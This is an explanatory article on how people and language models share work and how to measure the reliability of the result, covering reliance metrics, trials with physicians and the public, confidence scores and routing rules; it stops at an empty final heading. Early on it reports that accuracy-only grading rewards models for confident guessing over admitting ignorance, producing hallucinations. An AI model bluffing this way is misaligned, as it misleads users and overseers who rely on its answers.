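# How people and language models work together, and whether the work is reliable

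## The ways people and language models share work, and how to score them

A language model is a computer program that produces text one short piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing. People use assistants that run on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, write letters and reports, check calculations and build software. Most of this is shared work, in which either the person or the model produces something and the other does something with it. The quality of the result depends on both of them and on how they divide the job.

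Dividing the work is hard because a model's wrong answers read much like its right ones. Training rewards plausible text, and a plausible sentence need not be true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers mostly grade models on accuracy, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The confident falsehoods that result are usually called hallucinations, and even the strongest models still produce them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that confidently gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong. A human colleague who was guessing would probably hesitate or write something vaguer, but a model's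 output often gives the reader no such hint.

### Five arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the model advises and a person decides. For example, a tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord may keep the deposit, reads the answer, and decides what to do. Much ordinary use looks like this. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations with Claude models by their output. Explanations made up 17% and guidance another 11%.

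The model can also write a draft for a person to review. For example, someone asks for a reply to a customer's complaint, changes two sentences and sends it. Documents and reports made up 15% of the Claude conversations and 20% of those about work. Unlike someone taking advice, a reviewer usually has no answer of their own to compare with the model's, which matters a good deal for scoring.

The roles reverse when a person does the work and the model reviews it, as when a teacher writes an exam and asks the model to look for ambiguous questions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a protocol for accountants that uses both arrangements, depending on the stage of work and type of task. For some professional communication, the model leads the drafting and the accountant signs off. When a task depends on evaluative judgement, the accountant leads and the model acts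 as an adversarial reviewer, looking for weaknesses. The protocol does not allow the model to handle evaluative tasks alone at these stages, because they carry professional accountability.

People and models can also split the cases. For example, a shop's chatbot answers questions about delivery dates and passes disputed refunds to the staff. Anthropic (2026) found that customer-service work of this kind, including help with payments and billing, is common in the automated workflows that businesses build on its models. *GUIDE* (2026), a proposal for producing clinical guidelines, describes a variant in which the software does the bulk processing and experts review the cases that meet criteria they have set in advance. The proposal reserves this variant for tasks the software already does well.

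Last, a person can hand a whole task to an agent and supervise it. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, code or a browser. The treasurer of a sports club might ask one to build the club's website, check on it now and then, and try out the result. The person does much less of the work this way. When Anthropic compared how people produce blog posts and articles, it found that the median chat involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, contained a single human prompt. Research on how people supervise agents is still new. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) argues that earlier accounts of people working with agents gave limited guidance on supervision, and proposes a framework for supervising coding agents.

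### What reliability means

The reliability of shared work depends on how often the finished work is right, how serious the remaining errors are, and whether performance holds when the model gets worse. Studies most often report the share of right answers, which is the easiest of these to measure but doesn't show the other two. If two bookkeeping set-ups each make five mistakes in a hundred, one that pays forged invoices is less reliable than one that misfiles taxi receipts. A model can also get worse when the supplier replaces it or a new kind of case starts to arrive, even if people share the work with it in the same way as before.

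In an invented example, an office has 100 expense claims, each of which should be either paid or refused. An employee and a model separately judge every claim, and an auditor then establishes the right decision for each.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two cells in which only one of them is right decide what the office can gain by combining them. Their names and formulas come from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*:

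Opportunity = Pr(person right and model wrong) = 10%

Risk = Pr(person wrong and model right) = 20%

Opportunity is the share of claims on which the employee's answer would repair a mistake by the model. Risk is the share on which it would replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. Now imagine a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either of the two has it:

Perfect chooser's accuracy = Pr(model right) + opportunity = 80% + 10% = 90%

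Perfect chooser's gain over the better of the two = min(opportunity, risk) = 10 percentage points

The second formula follows from adding up the cells. The model's 80 successes are the 60 it shares with the employee plus the 20 that only it gets right, and the employee's 70 are the same 60 plus 10 others. The chooser gets all three groups right, for a total of 90, so subtracting the larger individual total, 80, leaves the smaller unshared group, 10.

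The employee's score of 70 and the model's score of 80 are therefore not enough to tell whether combining them is worthwhile, because that also depends on how far their mistakes overlap. If the model is right on every claim that the employee gets right, opportunity is zero and no method of choosing between them can beat the model. If they never fail on the same claim, only the employee is right on 20 claims and only the model on 30, so a perfect chooser scores 100.

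A perfect chooser would have to know the right answers beforehand, so none exists in practice. The figure is still useful as an upper limit on how well anyone can do by choosing between two finished answers. Discussion might raise performance above that limit, because it could lead a person to the right decision on a claim that the person and the model both got wrong at first.

### What the person does with the advice

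Now suppose the employee judges each claim before seeing the model's judgement, then makes a final decision. The two agree on 70 claims, 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and the employee keeps those answers. They disagree on the other 30. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates for these disagreements in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

Adoption of correct advice, which they call relative AI reliance or RAIR, covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the model right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer. Resistance to wrong advice, which they call relative self-reliance or RSR, covers the cases in which the person was first right and the model wrong, and is the share in which the person kept the right answer. If the employee accepts 14 of the 20 correct suggestions and holds out against 5 of the 10 wrong ones:

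RAIR = 14/20 = 70%

RSR = 5/10 = 50%

Final score = 60 + 14 + 5 = 79

The employee and the model together score 79, which beats the employee's 70. This is called augmentation, meaning that the person does better with the model than alone. The 79 falls short of the model's 80, so there is no complementarity, which requires the two together to do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, makes the same distinction but calls complementarity "synergy". Anthropic uses "augmentation" differently, for a collaborative style of conversation, whatever the quality of the result.

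The missing point is easy to trace. Compared with simply taking the model's answers, the employee rescued five claims and spoiled six, the six being correct suggestions that the employee turned down. As long as the agreed cases stay as they are, the general conditions are:

The pair beats the model when RSR × opportunity > (1 − RAIR) × risk

The pair beats the person when RAIR × risk > (1 − RSR) × opportunity

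In the office, the first comparison is 5 against 6 and the second is 14 against 5. When the model is stronger than the person, risk is larger than opportunity. Augmentation is then fairly easy to achieve, but complementarity requires the person to reject very little good advice and still catch a fair share of the bad.

People can learn when to overrule a model only if they can recognise its errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors from random ones. An employee may notice that the model misreads foreign receipts, which is a systematic error, and learn to overrule it on those. Random errors have no pattern to learn. If all the model's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the model if it is right more often than the person, and never follow it if it is right less often.

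In their own experiment, participants fell well short of the ideal. They judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a simple text classifier, which is much more limited than a language model. The reviews were chosen so that the advice was right half the time. The 100 people who saw the advice without an explanation had a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%. They scored 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6% for physicians using a tool that ran on Llama-4 Scout.

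### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right. Researchers count these cases in two ways, which give very different figures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten studies using each method.

The older convention looks only at the final decision and counts any wrong decision on a claim that the model got wrong as overreliance. In the office example, that is 15 of 20 claims, or 75%. Schemmer and colleagues consider only the claims that the model got wrong and the person initially got right. The employee gave up the right answer on 5 of those 10, or 50%. The rates differ because the older convention includes the ten claims that the employee and the model both had wrong from the start, where the model confirmed a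 mistake but didn't cause it. Underreliance changes even more, from 6 of the 80 claims that the model got right (7.5%) to 6 of the 20 on which the employee needed the help (30%). All four percentages describe the same employee's decisions on the same set of claims, so a reader comparing two studies should check the denominators first.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. The term describes a person's habit, whereas overreliance is a count of outcomes, and one can occur without the other. An employee who checks a claim carefully and still accepts a well-argued wrong answer has overrelied, but not for lack of checking. Chanda and colleagues write that automation bias would appear in the data as a high RAIR with an RSR close to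 zero, because the person accepts advice whether it is good or bad.

Asking people how much they trust the model can't replace these counts, because trust is an attitude and the counts measure reliance, which is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that somebody may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

### What an average conceals

Of the 22 experiments in that review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. In the office, accuracy rose from 70% to 79% when the employee had the model's advice, but the employee caught fewer of the model's mistakes. The catch rate measures how often the person gets a case right, or corrects it, when the model is wrong. Working alone, the employee was right on 10 of the 20 cases the model got wrong, a catch rate of 50%. With the model's advice, the employee was right on 5 of them, a catch rate of 25%.

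Both things can be true because accuracy is a weighted average:

Accuracy = Pr(model right) × person's accuracy on those cases + Pr(model wrong) × catch rate

Before the advice: 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 50% = 70%

After the advice: 0.80 × 92.5% + 0.20 × 25% = 79%

The claims on which the model is right carry four times the weight of the others, so a gain on them easily outweighs a loss on the rest. The more accurate the model, the less that loss affects the average. If the model is right 95% of the time, a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 25% lowers the average by only 1.25 points. The effect also appears in real data from July and August 2026. Shi and colleagues found that unaided raters had an accuracy of 62.5% and a catch rate of 36.2%, while raters with help from Google's Gemini had an accuracy of 64.5% and a catch rate of 21.8%. These were separate groups that may have differed in other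 ways.

A colleague who approves whatever the model proposes has a RAIR of 100%, an RSR of zero and a catch rate of zero. This colleague still scores 80, one point more than the employee who reads the claims, so an office judged on average accuracy alone would do best to stop reviewing.

The comparison changes if the model deteriorates. Suppose it now gets 60 claims right instead of 80, and the careful employee still ends up right on 92.5% of the claims the model gets right and 25% of those it gets wrong. The colleague who approves everything drops to 60, and the careful employee drops to 65.5. For each point of accuracy the model loses, the colleague loses a full point and the careful employee loses about two thirds of one. It is optimistic to assume the employee's rates stay the same, since a person used to a good model may be slow to notice a bad one. Still, an arrangement protects against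 a worse model only through its catch rate, and its average accuracy while the model is good tells us almost nothing about that rate. The catch rate also leaves out the severity of the errors. If the five errors the employee caught include the forged invoice, 25% understates the value of the review, and if they were all taxi receipts, it overstates it.

The way an office arranges the work determines which of these figures it can obtain. RAIR and RSR require the person's own answer before seeing the advice, which 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected. Someone reviewing a draft normally gives no such answer, so the office can measure only the catch rate and the number of good drafts that the reviewer made worse. When cases are split between the person and the model, the office can estimate opportunity and risk only if both answer some of the same cases. A task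 done with an agent involves many decisions, and a correct final product may hide a damaging step.

All of these measures need someone to establish the right answers for at least a sample, and the sample has to be larger than people tend to expect. The office's 25% is based on five claims out of twenty. If a model errs on one claim in twenty, the auditor would have to check about 400 claims to find twenty errors.

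## Testing whether the pair beats the person or the model alone

To decide whether an employee and a model should work together, an office needs to score the employee alone, the model alone, and the pair. All three scores have to come from the same cases, or from random samples of the same pool, because an easier batch of cases can raise a score more than working together does. The people who mark the answers shouldn't know who or what produced them.

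Researchers often leave out the model alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 comparisons from experiments on people working with generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), and only 171 included a score for the AI alone. That score matters in the office example, where the employee improves from 70 to 79 with the model's help but the model alone scores 80. Leaving out the person alone can also hide a loss. A pair that scores 79 beats a model that scores 75, but the person might have scored 85 alone. An office that tests the person and the model separately but never tests the pair has to guess which of the model's answers the employee would accept.

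The solo scores also depend on how the researchers obtain them. A physician "alone" may have the usual reference works and a search engine, or nothing. A model "alone" still needs someone to write up the case, and in most experiments a researcher does this with a complete description and a carefully worded request. The resulting score is a fair guide for an office whose cases arrive complete and in writing, but it overstates how well the model would do with cases that arrive as confused telephone calls.

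### The averages across experiments

The best-known collection of three-way comparisons is now dated. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. They found 106, which yielded 370 separate comparisons.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. It also includes a small correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small and one of about 0.5 is medium.

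On average, the pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64), so there was augmentation. There was no complementarity, because the pairs did worse than the better of the two parties alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the imaginary test, the pair would score 6.4 points above the person and 2.3 points below whichever party was stronger.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the model did better alone. Where people outscored the model, the pairs beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the model outscored people, the pairs did worse than the model, with a g of −0.54, though they did a good deal better than people alone. One group of researchers in the collection used the same interface and a model of the same accuracy for several tasks. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone, the model 73%, and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%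 alone, the model 73%, and the pair 69%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. Starting scores may also explain part of the pattern. In the office example, people who start at 81% need only a few good corrections to beat both solo scores, while people who start at 55% need to gain 18 points just to match the model.

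*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the experiments behind these averages predate the leading language models, and that many used simple classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In the 34 where people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better on average than the better party alone (0.19), but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. The results also varied enormously. An estimated 97.7% of the variation (the I² statistic) reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular office.

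*AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 update, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier review, but its results are similar. The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. Researchers who measure the AI alone may also study different kinds of task from those who don't. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe their checks of that work as small. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably has few studies of the newest models.

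### Physicians with a language model

Several experiments with physicians have scored the pair, the physician alone and the model alone. In the best known, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The same group's follow-up trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested 92 physicians on management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment, instead of diagnosis. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 physicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models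 for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, tested 42 orthopaedic physicians.

| Experiment | Model and date | Measure | Physicians alone | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4, late 2023 | Diagnostic reasoning (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance* | GPT-4, November 2023 to April 2024 | Management decisions (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
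| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5, published June 2026 | Right diagnosis among the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Li and colleagues, mid-level physicians | 2025 model, published July 2026 | Right first diagnosis | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% |
| Li and colleagues, senior physicians | as above | as above | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% |

The pair does not beat the model alone in any row. It beats the physicians alone in every row, but in the 2024 trial the difference was only 2 points after statistical adjustment, with an interval from −4 to 8, so it could be due to chance. The model's score in that trial is also uncertain, because it came from only three runs through the six cases. Its adjusted lead of 16 points over the physicians without GPT-4 had an interval from 2 to 30.

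Goh and colleagues suggest that access to such a strong model helped so little partly because of how the physicians worded their requests. The researchers had refined their own request to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the physicians typed whatever they thought best, and 29 of the 50 had used language models less than once a month or never. The trial didn't test this explanation. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, an October 2026 review, adds that the trial did not establish overconfidence as the cause either and showed only that access alone did not reliably help in that setting. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, later got a clear improvement by redesigning the workflow.

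In the management trial, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores by an adjusted 6.5 points, and the physicians who had it spent about two minutes longer on each case. They scored about the same as the model alone, although the confidence interval was wide enough for either to be several points ahead. The scoring probably favoured GPT-4 users somewhat, because graders gave credit for correct points and took nothing off for wrong ones, so a longer answer had more chances to score. After the researchers adjusted for answer length, the gain fell to 3.7 points. Separate ratings of the answers' potential harm differed little between the groups, which is some reassurance that GPT-4 wasn't adding dangerous advice that the main score ignored.

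The kidney trial best shows where the missing points went, because the physicians in the GPT-5 group answered once before they saw its suggestion and again afterwards. In 178 of their answers, the physician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The physicians switched to the right diagnosis in 85 of these, a RAIR of 47.8%, and didn't use the correct suggestion in the other 93. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. (The 69 appear to include answers on which GPT-5 was also right, so the figure isn't an RSR.) The physicians' problem was underreliance, so warning them to be more sceptical of the model would probably have lowered their scores.

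In the same trial, the size of the gain depended heavily on the baseline. The GPT-5 group scored 25.4% on their first answers and 57.5% on their final ones, a gain of 32 points. Their final score was only 20 points higher than the 37.2% scored by a separate group that never saw GPT-5. The first answers may have been weaker because the physicians knew that help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. In either case, the comparison with the separate group is safer, because it reflects how physicians perform when they can't revise their first answer.

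Li and colleagues had physicians diagnose 40 rare diseases twice on the same day, first without a model's suggestions and then with them. There was no separate comparison group, so part of the gain could come from a second look. Of the four models the researchers had tested first, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 36 of the 40 right, and the physicians saw suggestions from one of these three. Senior physicians with the model ended closer to the model's score than mid-level ones did, which fits the idea that people who know more can make better use of a suggestion.

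*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies published up to June 2025 and found that physicians with LLM assistance did slightly better than physicians alone (g = 0.20). It doesn't show whether the pairs beat the models, because the comparison was only with physicians. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 clinical studies of language models up to September 2025, but only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

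All the experiments in the table used written cases, which probably helps the model alone the most, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and left out most of what didn't matter. For this reason, Bentegeac and colleagues warn that their result can't justify letting GPT-5 diagnose by itself. The models tested were also no longer the strongest available by late 2026. A stronger model would raise the scores in the last column, and physicians would find it harder to beat those scores unless they changed how they used the advice.

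### Members of the public with a chatbot

The pair can fall much further below the model when the person is a layman who has to describe the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to act as though they had encountered the problem at home. For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

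Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing a course of action, so here the models' help failed even the test of augmentation.

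The transcripts show losses at two points, the first being when participants described their symptoms to the model. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Llama 3 fell from 99.2% to 67.0%, and Command R+ from 90.8% to 73.2%. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

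More information was lost when participants chose from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they were hardly better at picking out the good suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

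The researchers tried two ways of predicting this result without recruiting anyone, and neither could replace a test of the pair. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics had almost no relation to how well people did using the models. When a language model played the user, the simulated users did better than the real ones and varied less. Newer models may be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out, but finding out would take the same kind of test with real people.

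Conversation doesn't always lose information. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. People working with GPT-4o beat both, scoring about 24 points higher on average than they had alone. This is a clear case of complementarity with a model stronger than the average participant. People also improved with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored 39% alone, and on questions that the model couldn't answer alone.

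The results probably differ from Bean and colleagues' partly because a multiple-choice question gives the user a complete question to pass on and a short list of answers to check the model's reasoning against. Being able to argue back also seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and couldn't reply. People with the advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong, and the pairs achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available to a perfect chooser.

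They also found that skill at working with a model is partly separate from skill at the task. The people who did best alone tended to do well with the model, but the ranking changed, and those who were better at working out what the model knew gained more. An office can't tell from solo scores who will work best with the model, so it should test its own arrangement with the people who will use it.

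### Why stated confidence is not enough

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved that when a person and a model each say how sure they are, following the surer one is not guaranteed to improve the pair's results, and neither is any other rule of this kind.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense claim is valid. Each party gives a probability that the answer is yes, and both are perfectly calibrated, so that of all the claims to which a party gives 80%, exactly 80% are valid. A fixed rule C then turns the two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, into a final answer and takes nothing else into account. Peng and colleagues call the rule reliable if it never does worse than the weaker party, whatever the cases are like:

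Accuracy of C ≥ min(accuracy of party 1, accuracy of party 2), in every possible setting

This requirement is much weaker than complementarity. By the theorem, a rule can meet it only by always following the same party, except when the other party is completely certain.

In an invented example, an employee and a model in each of two offices judge 100 claims, and each is either 80% or 60% sure of any given answer. The pattern of answers is the same in both offices, which differ only in which answers are correct.

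| Claims | Employee | Model | Who is right in office A | Who is right in office B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 80% sure | 80% sure, same answer | Both on 60, neither on 5 | Both on 50, neither on 15 |
| 15 | 60% sure | 60% sure, same answer | Both on 5, neither on 10 | Both on all 15 |
| 10 | 80% sure | 60% sure, opposite answer | Model on all 10 | Employee on all 10 |
| 10 | 60% sure | 80% sure, opposite answer | Employee on all 10 | Model on all 10 |

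In office A, the employee is 80% sure on 75 claims and right on 60 of them, which is 80%. The employee is 60% sure on the other 25 and right on 15, which is 60%. The same sums work for the model, and for both parties in office B. All four are perfectly calibrated, and all four score 75 alone. Now apply the rule of following the surer party:

Office A: 60 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 65

Office B: 50 + 15 + 10 + 10 = 85

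Following the surer party gains ten points in one office and loses ten in the other, and no one can tell from the stated confidence which office is which. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same results, because the average always falls on the surer party's side. Following the less sure party reverses the results, scoring 85 in office A and 65 in office B. Only always following the employee, or always following the model, avoids a loss in both offices, with a score of 75 in each.

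Calibration is an average over all the claims on which a party feels equally sure. The employee's 80% is accurate across those 75 claims, but on the ten where the model disagrees, the employee is never right in office A and always right in office B. For the general proof, Peng and colleagues take any rule that sometimes departs from each party. For each departure, they build a set of cases in which it goes wrong, then combine these sets into one on which the rule does worse than every party.

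The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that pairs usually fail, and an office like B is possible. It also leaves several ways to do better. One party can have the final say except when the other is certain, as in tennis, where an automatic system can make the line calls. The guarantee then holds only if that party is completely certain, and 95% isn't enough. Combining answers can also work when the parties' errors are independent, which is why a majority of jurors can be more accurate than any one of them, but independence between a person and a model can't be assumed. The theorem also covers only rules that use nothing but the two probabilities. An employee who opens the receipt or asks the model to justify its answer may learn something the probabilities didn't include.

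The remaining way is to collect data on how the two parties' answers relate to the truth. If an auditor in office A checked the 20 claims on which the employee and the model disagreed, the pattern would be obvious. The office could then follow the less sure party on similar claims in future and score 85.

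## Deciding which cases go to the model and which to a person

If an office knows how its employee's answers and the model's answers relate to the truth, it can decide in advance who should handle each claim. In routing, a rule sends each case either to the model or to a person, often based on the model's confidence. Only one of them decides each case, so the employee spends no time on claims the model handles well. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces part of the idea of routing to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. Later research on "learning to defer" also considers who takes the rejected cases and how well they do.

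### Setting up the rule

In an invented example, the office has 1,000 past claims for which an auditor has established the right decision. The model judges each claim and gives a confidence score. The employee judges the same claims without seeing the model's answers. The office then groups the results by the model's confidence score.

| Model's confidence | Claims | Model right | Employee right |
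|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 (95%) | 390 (78%) |
| 75% | 300 | 225 (75%) | 195 (65%) |
| 50% | 200 | 100 (50%) | 115 (57.5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 700 (70%) |

The office first checks calibration, which is perfect in all three groups. It then sets a threshold and sends every claim below it to the employee. The employee does better than the model only in the bottom group, so the threshold should be between 50% and 75%.

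Gain over the model = share of cases routed to the person × (person's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

Gain = 20% × (57.5% − 50%) = 1.5 percentage points

The combined score is therefore 81.5%. Sending the middle group to the employee as well would lose 3 points, because the model is ten points better on those claims. Sending the employee 200 randomly chosen claims instead would lose 2 points. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses random routing as a baseline, which is a sensible way to check whether a confidence score helps.

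The employee also finds the low-confidence claims hard and scores well below the usual 70% on them. Routing these claims to the employee helps only because the model's accuracy on them falls even further.

The last step is to test the chosen threshold on new claims. The best of fifty thresholds will probably do worse on new claims than on the claims used to choose it, because some thresholds do well by luck.

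Average accuracy isn't enough to judge the rule. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) also measures the share of cases that go through automatically, the accuracy on those cases, the share of errors that the rule sends for review, and the share it lets through. In the office, 80% of claims go through automatically, and 87.5% of those are right. Half of the model's 200 errors reach the employee, who may or may not correct them, and the other half go through unchecked because the model was confident about them.

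Staff time also limits how many claims can go to a person. If the employee can handle only 100 claims, the threshold has to be lower, however good the employee is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies routing to experts who are in short supply, where feedback from people arrives late and covers only some of the cases. Similarly, an office that sends people only low-confidence claims gets incomplete feedback, and it won't learn about the model's confident mistakes unless someone also checks a few high-confidence claims.

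### Where the confidence score comes from

The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Another is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers can differ. If the answer is to pay a claim in 40 of 50 runs, the confidence is 80%. When answers are free text, a program first has to group those that mean the same thing. Measuring agreement takes more computation because of the extra runs, and it gives a high score to any mistake that the model makes every time.

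Calibration alone doesn't make either kind of score useful for routing. If a model gives 80% to every claim and is right on 80% of them, its scores are perfectly calibrated, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. But right and wrong answers get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

The usual measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and no separation gives 0.5. The office's table gives 0.78, while a model that gives every claim 80% gets 0.5.

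Developers can often repair calibration by rescaling a model's confidence scores, but this mostly preserves the order of the cases, so it can't improve separation much. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 had an average confidence of 97% on 554 decisions but was right on only 53%. Rescaling lowered the average confidence to 53%, but separation, measured by AUROC, went from 0.644 to 0.623. Reading the model's internal activity instead of asking for a number has a similar limit. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), predictions with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time. A small program that estimated confidence from that activity was much better calibrated, but had almost the same AUROC as the stated confidence.

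*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports typical AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. If an office sent those answers to an employee instead of discarding them, the employee would needlessly check more than half of the answers the model had right.

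It also matters when the office asks the model for its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.500 when it was asked before solving the problem and 0.791 when it was asked afterwards. Newer or more accurate models don't always give better confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five out of six leading models gave no useful information about whether their answers were right. That was a single unusual task, but it is a good reason to measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on the office's own cases before relying on it.

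### A fact-checking study in which routing worked

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had already established whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to make the same judgement by searching the web, picking out quotations and reasoning towards a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and used agreement among the rest as the confidence score.

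The model alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual online workers with no special training in fact-checking were right on 75.1%, and their majority verdict, based on an average of about 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right on 80.6%. The researchers accepted the model's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people scored 71.3% and the model 60.5%.

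Gain = 280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 14.6% × 10.8 points = 1.6 points

Combined score = 87.7% + 1.6 = 89.3%

This is complementarity, even though the model was clearly stronger than the people. The gain was about 30 more correct verdicts, and it required several human ratings on each of 280 sentences. The figure is also slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues had no separate training sentences and chose the 62% threshold on the same data that they used to measure the gain. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the model, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. However, we don't know how well the threshold would work on new sentences.

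### What to show the people who get the hard cases

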